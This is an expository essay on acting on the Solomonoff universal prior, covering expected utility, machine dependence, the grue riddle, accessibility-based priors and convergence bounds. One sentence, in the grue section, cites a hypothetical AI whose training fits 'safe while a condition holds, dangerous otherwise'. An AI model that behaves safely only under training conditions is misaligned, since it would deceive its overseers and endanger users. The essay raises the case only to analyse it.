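# Acting on the Solomonoff prior: expected utility, choice of machine, and unlikely hypotheses with large stakes

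## What is the universal prior, and what would it mean to act on it?

The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, is a probability distribution over all the hypotheses that a computer program can express. It gives every such hypothesis some probability, and each extra bit of program length roughly halves that probability. Ray Solomonoff proposed it as a general starting point for learning from evidence in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), and admitted in the abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results. Leonid Levin supplied much of the missing mathematics in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (1971), his Moscow dissertation under Andrei Kolmogorov.

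Most writing on the universal prior concerns prediction. Acting on the prior requires two further claims. The first is that an agent's probabilities should be the ones the prior yields after updating on the evidence. The second is that the agent should maximize expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the action with the highest total. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Problems arise mostly from holding both, because the prior gives some probability to every hypothesis that a program can express, and the decision rule lets a large enough payoff make up for a small probability.

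### Expected utility and the source of the probabilities

Decision theorists write an agent's aims as a utility function, which gives a number u(a, h) for how good things turn out if the agent does a and hypothesis h is true. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers, with each hypothesis counting in proportion to its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(h) · u(a, h)

The rule is to choose the act with the largest sum, even if that act will probably leave the agent worse off. For example, most people with fire insurance pay premiums for years and get nothing back, but the policy can still be the right choice because a fire would cost so much.

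An agent starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before any data, and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior, the probability after the data. For two rival hypotheses, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses assign to the data. If both assign the data the same probability, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so any preference between the two has to come from the prior.

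In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) sketches what has become the standard view among Bayesians, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, a rational agent must have coherent degrees of belief and update them by Bayes' rule, but the choice of prior is left open. Two agents with the same evidence and utilities may therefore make opposite choices without either making a mistake.

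People have often chosen priors by the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, show that people who claim the same ignorance can get very different results, depending on which possibilities they treat as equal. In their example, 1,000 balls are drawn, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. An agent who is indifferent about the number of black draws, from 0 to 1,000, gives "all black" a probability of 1 in 1,001. An agent who is indifferent about the exact sequence of colours gives it 1 in 2^1000, or about 1 in 10^301. The principle fails for an infinite list of hypotheses, because equal shares would all have to be zero. There are infinitely many programs, so any prior over them has to favour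 some above others.

### Programs as descriptions

Solomonoff proposed favouring hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, trace the idea to a report he wrote in November 1960. He had attended Rudolf Carnap's courses on probability in Chicago and wanted a theory of inductive reasoning without the shortcomings of Carnap's. In the report, he counted a sequence of symbols as simple, and gave it a high prior probability, if it had a very short description. A sequence whose shortest description takes n binary digits gets probability 2^−n.

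"Description" here means a program for a general-purpose computer. The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can produce the output of any other Turing machine when given a coded description of that machine followed by its input. A desktop computer with unlimited memory would be universal. The length of each description depends on the universal machine's programming language.

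The length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine U print an object x is the Kolmogorov complexity of x:

K(x) = the smallest length(p) among programs p with U(p) = x

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of one thousand 9s with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop can print the 9s, but the shortest program for the random digits is not much shorter than one that contains the digits themselves, which takes about 3,300 bits. K is also defined for hypotheses, as the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities the hypothesis assigns. The name "Kolmogorov complexity" is a little unfair to Solomonoff, who, as Gács and Vitányi point out, had the notion first, as a by-product of his search for a prior.

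If every binary string of length n gets the weight 2^−n, the 2^n strings of that length have a total weight of 1, so the sum over all lengths is infinite. Solomonoff's early papers damped the sum with an ad hoc factor. Later work instead allowed only self-delimiting programs, which mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. One way to do this, which Levin uses in a code for pairs of strings, is to write every bit twice and finish with 01. The string 101 becomes 11001101, and a reader who takes the bits two at a time knows on reaching 01 that the string is over. This code turns n bits into 2n + 2, and more efficient ones exist.

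The weights of self-delimiting programs behave like probabilities. If fair coin tosses fill the input tape, the chance that it begins with a particular program of n bits is 2^−n. No tape can begin with two different self-delimiting programs, so these chances add up to at most 1. This result, called the Kraft inequality, justifies using 2^−K as a prior.

### Two definitions of one prior

The first definition of the universal prior keeps the coin tosses. Take a universal machine that reads its input tape from left to right and prints symbols it can never take back, and feed it random bits. The universal prior M gives each string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, writes it as a sum:

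M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

"Minimal" means the program has no spare bits at the end, so the sum counts nothing twice. A given 10-bit program appears at the start of one random tape in 1,024, and a given 20-bit program at the start of about one in a million. Shorter programs are more likely because fewer coin tosses have to match their bits.

One can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^−length(p) to a total whenever the output of a program p turns out to begin with x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x later. M is lower semicomputable, meaning that it can be approximated from below, but it is not computable.

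Some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. Their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards x followed by 0 or x followed by 1, so at every step the two continuations together have less probability than x had. A distribution that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. Solomonoff wanted to rescale M to remove the loss, which led to a long technical argument with Levin. Hutter notes that rescaling is possible, but that the rescaled version can no longer be approximated from below.

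Anyone who means to act on M faces the question of what value to give the missing probability. Some authors have read it as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg objects that the end of the world could be written into the sequence of observations like any other possibility. He regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device, useful because no program can list exactly the machines that never stop producing output, while listing all machines, including those that stop, is easy.

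The second definition starts from hypotheses in place of random tapes. Each hypothesis ν is a rule that gives a probability to every finite string. "The coin is fair" gives 2^−n to every string of n bits. "All ones" gives probability 1 to 111 and 0 to 110. Gács and Vitányi have an example that mixes law with chance: every even-numbered digit comes from π, and every odd-numbered digit is random. A short program computes those probabilities, although no program could be relied on to print the sequence. The mixture ξ takes all the semimeasures that are approximable from below, weights each by its complexity, and adds them up:

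ξ(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν(x)

M and ξ agree up to a constant factor that is the same for every string x. Will Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, describe a kind of program that makes this plausible. It begins with the code of some machine T, which then uses the rest of the tape as a supply of random bits. If the code of T is 13 bits long, one random tape in 8,192 begins with it, and the output then follows whatever distribution T generates. Running the universal machine on a random tape is therefore equivalent to sampling from a mixture: a hypothesis is picked at random, with shorter ones more likely, and data is then sampled from it. Nathan Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, cites a sharper result by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter, who proved that varying the machine in M gives exactly the same family of distributions as varying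 the weights in ξ.

A constant factor and the choice of machine both matter little to a predictor with unlimited data, but either can matter a good deal to someone deciding about a single ticket.

### Why no program can replace it

Prediction and betting need conditional probabilities. Given data x, the probability that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x), which is harder to estimate than M itself. Estimates of the numerator and denominator both increase, but at different rates, so the estimated ratio may rise, fall and rise again, and we can't tell when it has settled.

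A cleverer method would not help. The reason is an argument that Hilary Putnam made against Carnap in 1963 and that Sterkenburg restates. Given any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence one bit at a time by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and choosing a bit that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never does better on it than a coin flip. So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. The universal prior does learn every such pattern, in a sense that convergence theorems make exact, so it cannot be computable.

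Nobody can act on the universal prior itself, only on an approximation of it. Whether an agent should act on the prior's probabilities is therefore a question about an ideal, just as much of epistemology is about what a reasoner with unlimited time and memory would believe.

### Dominance and the bound on extra loss

The most useful property of the mixture takes one line to prove. All the terms in the sum are zero or more, so the whole is at least as large as any single term:

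ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x), where w is the weight of ν

This property is called dominance. It holds for any mixture with positive weights, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states it in that general form. For the universal mixture, w is 2^−K(ν), and M inherits the property up to the constant factor. Any string that has positive probability under a computable hypothesis therefore has at least a fixed positive fraction of that probability under the universal prior. The fraction depends on the hypothesis but does not shrink as the data grow.

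Dominance puts a limit on how badly the mixture can predict. The usual yardstick is logarithmic loss: a predictor that gave probability q to what then happened loses log(1/q), in bits if the logarithm has base 2. A forecast of one half costs 1 bit, a forecast of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits, and a correct forecast made with certainty costs nothing. Over a run of data the losses add while the probabilities multiply, so the total loss of a predictor is log(1/P(x)), where P(x) is the probability it gave to the whole string. The regret of the mixture against a rival ν is the difference between their totals:

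regret = log(1/ξ(x)) − log(1/ν(x)) = log(ν(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log(1/w)

The last step uses dominance again. For a hypothesis with a 13-bit program, w is 2^−13 and the regret is at most 13 bits, however many observations there are. A person who guesses coin tosses at even odds loses as much in 13 tosses. Young derives the same limit for M, where the bound is the length of the program that makes the universal machine imitate the rival. As Sterkenburg stresses, the result holds on every sequence and needs no assumption about how the data arise.

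This guarantee is strong for a predictor but less useful to an agent with something at stake, because logarithmic loss counts every prediction equally, whether a penny or a life depends on it. The bound also doesn't require the 13 bits to be spread evenly across predictions. The mixture could lose all of them at one step, by giving a probability of 1 in 8,192 to the outcome that occurs, and that could be the step on which the agent had bet.

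### A bet on three hypotheses

Suppose an agent has three hypotheses that each gave its data the same probability. Their shortest programs are 10, 13 and 20 bits long. The data don't change their relative odds, which are still set by the prior weights 2^−10, 2^−13 and 2^−20, or 1,024 to 128 to 1. If the agent ignores all other hypotheses, the third has a probability of 1 in 1,153, which is under 0.1%.

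Someone now offers a ticket that costs 1 and pays a prize only if the third hypothesis is true. For now, let utility equal money.

| Hypothesis | Program | Odds | Probability | Gain from buying, prize 1,000 | Gain from buying, prize 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 bits | 1,024 | 88.8% | −1 | −1 |
| Second | 13 bits | 128 | 11.1% | −1 | −1 |
| Third | 20 bits | 1 | 0.087% | +999 | +9,999 |
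| Expected gain | | | | −0.13 | +7.67 |

With a prize of 1,000, the ticket has an expected value of about 0.87, which is less than its price, so the agent should refuse it. With a prize of 10,000, the expected value is about 8.7, so the agent should buy it. The turning point is a prize of 1,153. The agent learns nothing between the two offers about which hypothesis is true, and it is still more than 99.9% sure that the ticket will lose.

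The sum is easier to follow in terms of stakes, meaning the difference in utility between the available acts if a given hypothesis is true. Buying loses 1 if either of the first two hypotheses holds, and their odds add up to 1,152. If the third holds, buying gains 999 or 9,999, at odds of 1. So the agent compares 1,152 with 999 in the first case and with 9,999 in the second. An unlikely hypothesis can decide the act if its odds times its stakes exceed the total for the hypotheses that favor the other act. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's odds, so its stakes must double to have the same effect. If the third program were 30 bits long, the agent would buy only for a prize above about 1.2 million.

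Many sensible people would follow the advice at these figures and pay 1 for a 1 in 1,153 chance of winning 10,000. In an ordinary lottery, someone who buys tickets in thousands of separate draws can expect wins and losses to even out, which is part of why expected value is a comfortable guide. But a thousand tickets on the third hypothesis would all win or all lose together, because the hypothesis is either true or false. The probability of 1 in 1,153 is also calculated from the lengths of three programs on one machine, not from how often such hypotheses turn out to be true.

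The example also simplifies the calculation by leaving out infinitely many other hypotheses that fit the same data. Most of them have much longer programs, but the universal prior gives them all some weight, and under some of them buying or refusing the ticket would have other consequences. An agent that acted on the prior would have to include them all.

AIXI, an idealised agent due to Hutter, acts on the universal prior. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, weights each by the prior and by how well it fits the record so far, and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes that this makes AIXI the best possible agent under its own prior. Like that prior, AIXI is not computable, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the big crux.

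The original AIXI receives its reward as a signal from the environment, but the question of how to act on the prior applies to any utility function. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward with a general utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. It shows that a best policy exists if this function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future have very little effect on utility. Without that condition, there may be no best policy. In the paper's example, an agent ought to take a certain action at some point, but taking it one step later is always better.

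## How much do the odds depend on the machine and the language?

The agent with the ticket had three hypotheses, whose programs were 10, 13 and 20 bits long on one universal machine. A second machine could run programs just as the first does, except that it swaps the 10-bit and 20-bit programs. It is still universal, because it can run an interpreter for the first. The third hypothesis has the 10-bit program on this machine, so its probability rises from 0.087% to 88.8%. With the same evidence and utilities, the agent should now buy the ticket for any prize above about 1.13, whereas before the prize had to exceed 1,153.

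Changing the machine changes the odds by at most a constant factor, as defenders of the universal prior usually point out, but that factor can be large enough to reverse a single decision.

### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be universal machines. Since U can imitate any machine, some string of bits makes U treat the rest of its input as V would. Call the shortest such string the translator, and let c be its length. If p is V's shortest program for x, then the translator followed by p makes U print x. U may have a shorter program for x, but its shortest one can't be longer than this:

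K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

Müller proves the theorem in these few steps in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Exchanging the machines gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + d, where d is the length of V's translator for U. The two complexities of x therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translator. The same bound holds for every x, and also for hypotheses.

The theorem implies that the choice of machine matters little when there is a lot of data. A one-megabyte file has 8 million bits, and a 300-bit translator changes its complexity by less than a hundredth of one percent of that length. If a computable process generates the data, the predictions from both machines' priors also converge to the correct probabilities, with probability one.

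The odds between two hypotheses depend on the difference between their program lengths, and changing the machine can alter that difference by as much as the combined length of the two translators. Suppose each translator is 100 bits long. If one hypothesis takes 300 bits on U and its rival takes 400, the prior favours the first by 2^100 to 1. Under the theorem, the first could take 400 bits on V and the second 300, which would favour the second by 2^100 to 1. The change of machine would then have moved the odds by a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60.

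Evidence can undo this, at a rate of one bit for each independent observation that is twice as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. If the question is whether a coin has two heads or is fair, each toss that lands heads is such an observation, so 200 heads in a row would be enough, which might take half an hour. In the ticket example, though, both hypotheses predict everything the agent has seen equally well. The agent has to wait for their predictions to differ, and they may first differ on the event it is betting on.

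### Which comes first, the machine or the string?

Sterkenburg stresses that the theorem depends on the order in which one chooses things. With the machines chosen first, one constant covers every string. With the string chosen first, there is no limit on how far a choice of machines can move its complexity:

For all U and V there is a c such that, for every x, |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

For every x and every n there are U and V such that |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| > n

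Müller gives an example of the second statement. Let s be the result of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, s almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so its probability is around 2^−1,000,000. A second machine prints s if its input is 0, and otherwise drops the leading 1 and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. This machine is universal, with a translator of a single bit, and it gives s a probability of more than one half. The translator in the other direction has to contain s, so it is about a million bits long, and the invariance theorem holds for this pair with a constant of about a million.

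The order of choices matters for probabilities too. Sterkenburg notes that for two fixed machines and a sequence of growing length t, the t-th roots of the two probabilities converge. If the probabilities differ by a factor of 2^200, the roots differ by about 15% after a thousand symbols and by 0.014% after a million, even though the probabilities still differ by the same factor. Convergence of the roots also doesn't make the two priors agree about the next symbol on every sequence. Agreement is even less assured for computable approximations of the prior, and the philosopher Sven Neth bases a dilemma on this.

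An agent making a decision already has particular hypotheses to consider but still has to choose a machine, so the second statement describes its situation better than the first.

### Blending in a favourite

The machine with the million coin tosses looks like a trick, but the general method behind it is simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, state it as a lemma about mixtures. Take any universal mixture ξ whose weights a program can approximate from below, and any admissible hypothesis ρ, meaning one of the semimeasures that ξ already includes. Choose positive fractions q and r that add up to at most 1. Then

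ξ′ = q · ξ + r · ρ

is also a universal mixture. To prove this, multiply every weight in ξ by q and add r to the weight of ρ. Every hypothesis still has a positive weight, the weights still add up to at most 1, and a program can still approximate them from below. Nothing else is required of a universal mixture.

The fraction r can be any value below 1, such as 0.999. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter showed that varying the machine gives the same distributions as varying the weights, so some universal machine produces the new mixture. Therefore, for any admissible hypothesis and any probability below 1, some universal machine gives the hypothesis at least that much prior mass.

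The change barely weakens the guarantee that made the universal prior attractive. By dominance, the total logarithmic loss of ξ′ is at most log(1/q) above that of ξ, which is about 10 bits when q is 0.001. A predictor can tolerate so small a loss, but Leike and Hutter use the lemma to show that an agent may not be able to tolerate the change. They build a "dogmatic" prior that keeps AIXI on almost any chosen course of action, and conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem of its own.

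### Grue emeralds

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" raises the same difficulty about words. Call an emerald grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but they predict different colors for the first emerald dug up after that date.

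"Grue" seems contrived to English speakers because its definition includes a date. A speaker who grew up with "grue", and with "bleen" for the reverse, would find "green" contrived for the same reason, since they would have to define it as grue before the date and bleen after it. A programming language can have either pair of words built in, and programs that use the built-in pair are shorter.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an arithmetical example. An unknown function maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict its value at 0. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (modulo 19) also fits the observations and gives 9. In all, 19^16 functions fit, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible values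 at 0. A statistician's preference for small families of functions doesn't settle the choice, because both guesses belong to families of 361 functions, the first to those of the form ax + b and the second to those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The second family seems contrived only to someone who already prefers linear functions.

To apply the mixing lemma to the grue riddle, let ρ be the grue rule and give it 0.999 of the prior. The rule predicts every green emerald before the date with certainty, so no emerald seen by then counts against it. When the date arrives, the agent gives odds of at least 999 to 1 that the next emerald is blue. If it is green, the agent loses about 10 bits or more on that emerald, drops the grue rule, and from then on predicts as the original prior would have. But it may already have lost everything it had by betting on blue.

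Ebtekar and colleagues apply the riddle to AI training. If some condition holds throughout a system's training on safe responses but not afterwards, the training fits "safe while the condition holds, dangerous otherwise" just as well as it fits "safe".

### Small languages

The obvious remedy is to require a machine too simple to have a million coin tosses or a favourite rule built in. Several very small languages exist, and one can count the bits.

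The computer scientist John Tromp designed binary lambda calculus, in which every program is a function. The bits 00 start a function, 01 applies one expression to another, and a run of ones ending in a zero stands for an input, with the number of ones showing which input it is. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010. Tromp's interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes a little over 200 bits. Binary combinatory logic is smaller still: 00 and 01 stand for two built-in functions, and 1 applies one expression to another. These are the lengths of four elementary functions in the two languages:

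| Function | Binary lambda calculus | Binary combinatory logic |
|---|---|---|
| Return the input unchanged | 4 bits | 8 bits |
| Take two inputs, return the first | 7 bits | 2 bits |
| Take two inputs, return the second | 6 bits | 5 bits |
| Take x, y and z, apply x to z, and apply the result to y applied to z | 23 bits | 2 bits |

Neither language is rigged, and a reasonable person could call either one the simplest possible. In the first, the function that returns its input has 8 times the weight of the function that returns the first of two inputs. In the second, it has only 1/64 of that function's weight. The odds between these two functions, which are among the simplest, therefore differ by a factor of 512 between the languages. Between the first and last rows of the table, they differ by a factor of 2^25, or about 34 million.

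The differences are larger for larger programs. Gregory Chaitin, a founder of the field, built a universal machine in a dialect of the programming language LISP and published the programs behind its constants. In the third version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, he shows that the complexity of a string is at most twice its length plus 140 bits. The 140 bits are the length of a program that decodes strings written with doubled bits, which has 20 characters of 7 bits each. In the dialect used in the alternative version, the program needs two more pairs of brackets, which raises the constant to 168. The extra 28 bits reduce the program's prior weight by a factor of about 270 million. For a more economical code, which states the length of the string first, the constant goes from 441 in the first dialect to 525 in the second. The book version uses another variant, where the 140 bits become 469.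 These constants are upper limits because they come from the programs Chaitin happened to write, and shorter programs might narrow the gaps.

Keeping the language small helps somewhat, because a machine with a 200-bit description can't contain a million random bits, so nobody can use it to make Müller's string probable. But small languages can still differ by tens or hundreds of bits, and a shift of about ten bits was enough to change the decision about the ticket. Someone also has to choose how to measure smallness. Hutter had suggested admitting only machines with a short translator on some reference machine, and Leike and Hutter consider also requiring a short translator in the other direction. They answer that this only moves the choice to the reference machine.

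Their own examples show that the test would be weak even if the reference machine were settled. The dogmatic prior has a setting, ε, that determines how badly things must be going before the agent leaves its favoured course. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the rigged machine needs only 10 bits to run the good one. The good machine can run the rigged one with a program that describes the good machine, the favoured course and ε, plus a constant. If the favoured course is easy to describe, both translators are short. The test therefore excludes only machines rigged in favour of something complicated. The grue rule is fairly simple, so a machine rigged in its favour could pass.

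Sterkenburg doubts that the theory can support the search for a natural machine. The theorems used to support the universal prior apply equally to all universal machines, so an argument for one machine has to come from outside the theory. He thinks such an argument will look much like an argument for a particular set of assumptions about the world. He adds that for any computable prediction method, someone could design a universal machine on which the method counts as an approximation of the universal prior.

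### Averaging over all machines

Müller tried to avoid choosing a machine by averaging over all of them, giving little weight to the unnatural ones. He started from the difference in length between the two translators in the example of the million tosses. The rigged machine can simulate the ordinary one with a one-bit translator, while the ordinary machine needs a million-bit translator to simulate the rigged one. If unnatural machines are generally hard to simulate, a process in which machines simulate each other at random should seldom reach them.

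The process is a random walk over universal machines. At each step, the current machine gets one bit of input, and its successor is the machine that behaves as the current one does after reading that bit. At least one of the two possible successors is universal. If both are, a coin toss decides between them, and if only one is, the walk moves to that one. If, over many steps, the share of time spent at each machine settled down to a fixed distribution that was the same from every starting point, these shares would be natural weights for the machines. The probability of a string would then be the weighted average of its probabilities under all the machines, and there would be no need to choose a reference machine.

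No such distribution exists. Müller proves this by constructing an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it behaves from then on like an ordinary universal machine, and if not, it becomes Mᵢ₊₁. Every machine in the chain is universal, because a run of zeros always leads back to the ordinary one. But the way back keeps getting narrower. The chance of taking it is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂, 1/8 at M₃, and the chance of never taking it at all is

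1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289

A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has at least a 29% chance of never returning. The share of time the walk spends at any given machine approaches zero, so every machine would get a weight of zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because each machine in the chain mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

The method does work on some restricted sets of machines. In one of Müller's examples, whenever a certain string u appears in the input, the machine restarts as a fixed universal machine. The walk then keeps returning to that machine, and the weights settle, but they depend on the choice of u and of the fixed machine.

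Müller's second argument is more general. Given any set of machines on which his method works, we can apply the same computable reshuffling to all their outputs, so that each machine prints some other string wherever it used to print x. The method works equally well on the new set but gives different probabilities. Reshuffling the outputs amounts to renaming the things that the strings describe, much as a speaker of grue and bleen renames the colours. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will meet this obstacle. This is a theorem for his own method, but only an argument by analogy for methods that nobody has thought of yet. The analogy is strong, because it is hard to see how mathematics alone could justify choosing one set of names over another.

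### Accessibility in place of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues, writing in September 2026, give up on absolute simplicity. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they instead want a predictor that does nearly as well as any method its user could actually have obtained. We can fault a forecaster for losing to a method that anyone could have downloaded, but not for losing to a rival with next year's results written into its code, because the forecaster had no way to obtain that code.

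They measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. One can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing it out, by giving a compressed file to someone with the software to open it, by sending a one-line download command to someone with an internet connection, or by saying "Text of Hamlet" to someone who knows the play by heart. The instructions get shorter as the recipient has more to draw on. They call everything an agent can draw on its information vantage point.

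To make this exact, they give the universal machine U a second input tape. The first tape holds the program, as before. The second, the oracle, holds an infinite string q with all the background information, which one can picture as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A program can look things up on the oracle tape at the cost of stating where to look. The prior is then the usual one with q available throughout:

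M^q(x) = the probability that U, with oracle q and a random program, prints an output that begins with x

This is meant to deal with the choice of language. If the agent knows a language that suits its problem better than U's own, then q contains an interpreter for it. A short program can find and use that interpreter, so it needs to include only the interpreter's address in q instead of a full translator.

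The rivals are predictors μ_p, where p is any program, even an infinitely long one. To get μ_p, run p with random bits on the oracle tape and see how often the output begins with x. The comparison also needs a measure of how much p reveals about the data x to someone who already has q:

I(p : x, given q) = log( M^(p and q)(x) / M^q(x) )

If access to p makes x a thousand times more probable, p carries about 10 bits of information about x. The regret theorem states that for every p, q and x,

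regret of M^q against μ_p ≤ I(p : x, given q) + a constant that depends only on U

The proof bounds the regret, log(μ_p(x)/M^q(x)), in three steps. The first step uses M^p, the universal prior with p on its oracle tape. A short fixed instruction makes the machine swap its two tapes, so that it runs p and uses its random program as the source of random bits. M^p(x) is therefore at least a fixed fraction of μ_p(x), the same for every p, and the regret is at most log(M^p(x)/M^q(x)) plus a constant. Second, multiplying and dividing by the probability of x given both p and q splits this logarithm into the information about x that p adds to q, minus the information about x that q adds to p. Third, the subtracted term can't be negative by more than a constant, because a machine can ignore a tape. Dropping that term therefore raises the bound by at most a constant, which gives the theorem.

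The older bound on regret grows with the whole length of the rival's program p, while the new one grows only with how much p reveals about the data x. If p consists of a short algorithm followed by an endless supply of random bits, its length is infinite and the older bound is useless. But p may still reveal almost nothing about x, in which case the regret is small.

A second theorem limits how much information p can carry about x if a short program r, with access to q and to random bits, generates p. On average, p then carries at most as many bits of information about x as the length of r in bits, plus a constant. By the same inequality, the chance of exceeding that by 20 bits is about one in a million, again up to a constant factor. Ebtekar and colleagues combine this with the assumption that all physical processes, including engineers' thinking, are computable. It follows that no one who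 starts from q is likely to produce a predictor that does much better than M^q. They do not claim that M^q will predict well, since the world may be hard to predict from the agent's position, in which case every method available to the agent will do badly.

### Whether the subjectivity comes back

According to an appendix to the paper, if the background information is finite, one can build it into the machine, and M^q is then the ordinary universal prior on another universal machine. The proposal therefore still requires choosing a machine, but it gives a reason for the choice, which is that the machine should contain what the agent knows.

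Ebtekar and colleagues hope for a "Schelling point" in the choice of the underlying bare machine U, meaning an option that people settle on because each expects the others to. They suggest choosing U for its closeness to physics and for the small constants it gives in their theorems. If several candidates remain, q can hold interpreters for all of them, and each adds only the length of a pointer. This is a sensible convention, but the theorem holds for every universal U, with its own constant, so it can't rule out a U with the grue rule blended in at 999 to 1. That blend would add only about 10 bits to the constant.

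Two people with different information will have different odds even if they agree on U, and most Bayesians would accept that. The arrangement of the information also matters, which is harder to accept. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible 410-page book. The library is useless as an oracle because directions to a book in it are as long as the book. If someone put *Hamlet* on an altar and left the rest on the shelves, the directions to *Hamlet* would be short. In their simple code for whole numbers, the number 1 takes 1 bit and the number 1,000,000 takes 39. Moving an item from the millionth place on the tape to the first could therefore raise the weight of a hypothesis that uses it by a factor of up to 2^38, although the agent has learned nothing.

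The agent also has to decide what counts as background and what counts as data. Suppose it has a record of n zeros in a row and wants the probability that a 1 comes next. If it treats the zeros as data, that probability goes to zero as n grows, because the regret against the rule "always 0" has to stay bounded. If it puts the zeros on the oracle tape and starts predicting afresh, the probability stays above a fixed positive number for every n. Some short program prints a 1 whatever the oracle contains, and if that program has 10 bits, the probability never falls below 1 in 1,024. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that the first procedure keeps the total loss over a lifetime low, while the second keeps the loss low in each new episode. That tradeoff is reasonable for a forecaster. The theorem supports both procedures, but an agent with a great deal at stake on the 1 gets very different answers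 from the same facts depending on which one it uses.

The theorem also covers only logarithmic loss, which rewards a forecaster for hedging. An agent that must choose one act can't hedge in that way. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the bound fails when loss is the number of wrong guesses. Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which a predictor based on M^q guesses every bit wrong, while one of the two rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. Both rules are so short that they carry almost no information about the sequence, so the theorem's bound would allow almost no regret, but the actual regret grows without limit. No computable process could produce this sequence, since building it requires the exact values of M^q. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that a bound exists for other kinds of loss if it allows for such uncomputable information, but they leave its form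 and proof to later work.

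## Does rationality require an agent to use this prior?

The claim that rational agents must use the universal prior M could mean that their probabilities must be the ones obtained by updating M. It could mean only that they must predict about as well as M in the long run, by any method. Or it could mean that they must act on M's odds in a single choice, such as whether to buy the ticket on the third hypothesis.

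An agent can meet the long-run standard without holding M. Many other priors predict nearly as well over time but give very different odds on the ticket. An agent that holds M has to act on M's odds only if it should also maximize expected utility. Most of the theorems in favour of the universal prior concern long-run prediction, so without further argument they don't show that an agent should hold M or maximize expected utility.

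### What the convergence theorems guarantee

If a program of K bits prints everything an agent will ever observe, a predictor that always guesses the bit M favours will make at most K wrong guesses in total. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a short proof. When a guess is wrong, M gave the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so the probability M assigns to the whole record falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability never falls below 2^−K, so it can halve at most K times.

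Rathmanner and Hutter put the guarantee in terms of the probability that M gives to each bit x_t after seeing all the earlier ones:

Σ (1 − M(x_t | earlier bits)) ≤ K · ln 2

Each term is one minus the probability M assigned to what actually happened. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, these terms add up to at most 693 over all time, so they must shrink towards zero and M becomes nearly certain of the right answer.

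If the world involves chance, even someone who knows the true probabilities will often guess wrong. The comparison is then with this informed predictor. Let K be the complexity of the true source, and let E be the number of wrong guesses that the informed predictor expects to have made so far. Leike's bound for the universal predictor is

expected extra wrong guesses ≤ K · ln 4 + √(2 · E · K · ln 16)

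For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, this allows about 2,500 extra errors (25%) by the time the informed predictor has made 10,000 errors, and about 23,700 (2.4%) by the time it has made a million. Leike also proves a much tighter bound for sources whose probabilities stay away from one half. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and also takes 100 bits to describe, the expected total of extra errors never exceeds about 700.

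Rathmanner and Hutter's bound on future errors depends on what the agent has already seen. In their example, the agent repeatedly sees an image that takes about a million bits to describe. The original bound allows roughly a million errors. After one complete showing, a very short program can produce the rest by copying, so the bound on future errors becomes small. If the future will be nothing like the past, the bound stays high.

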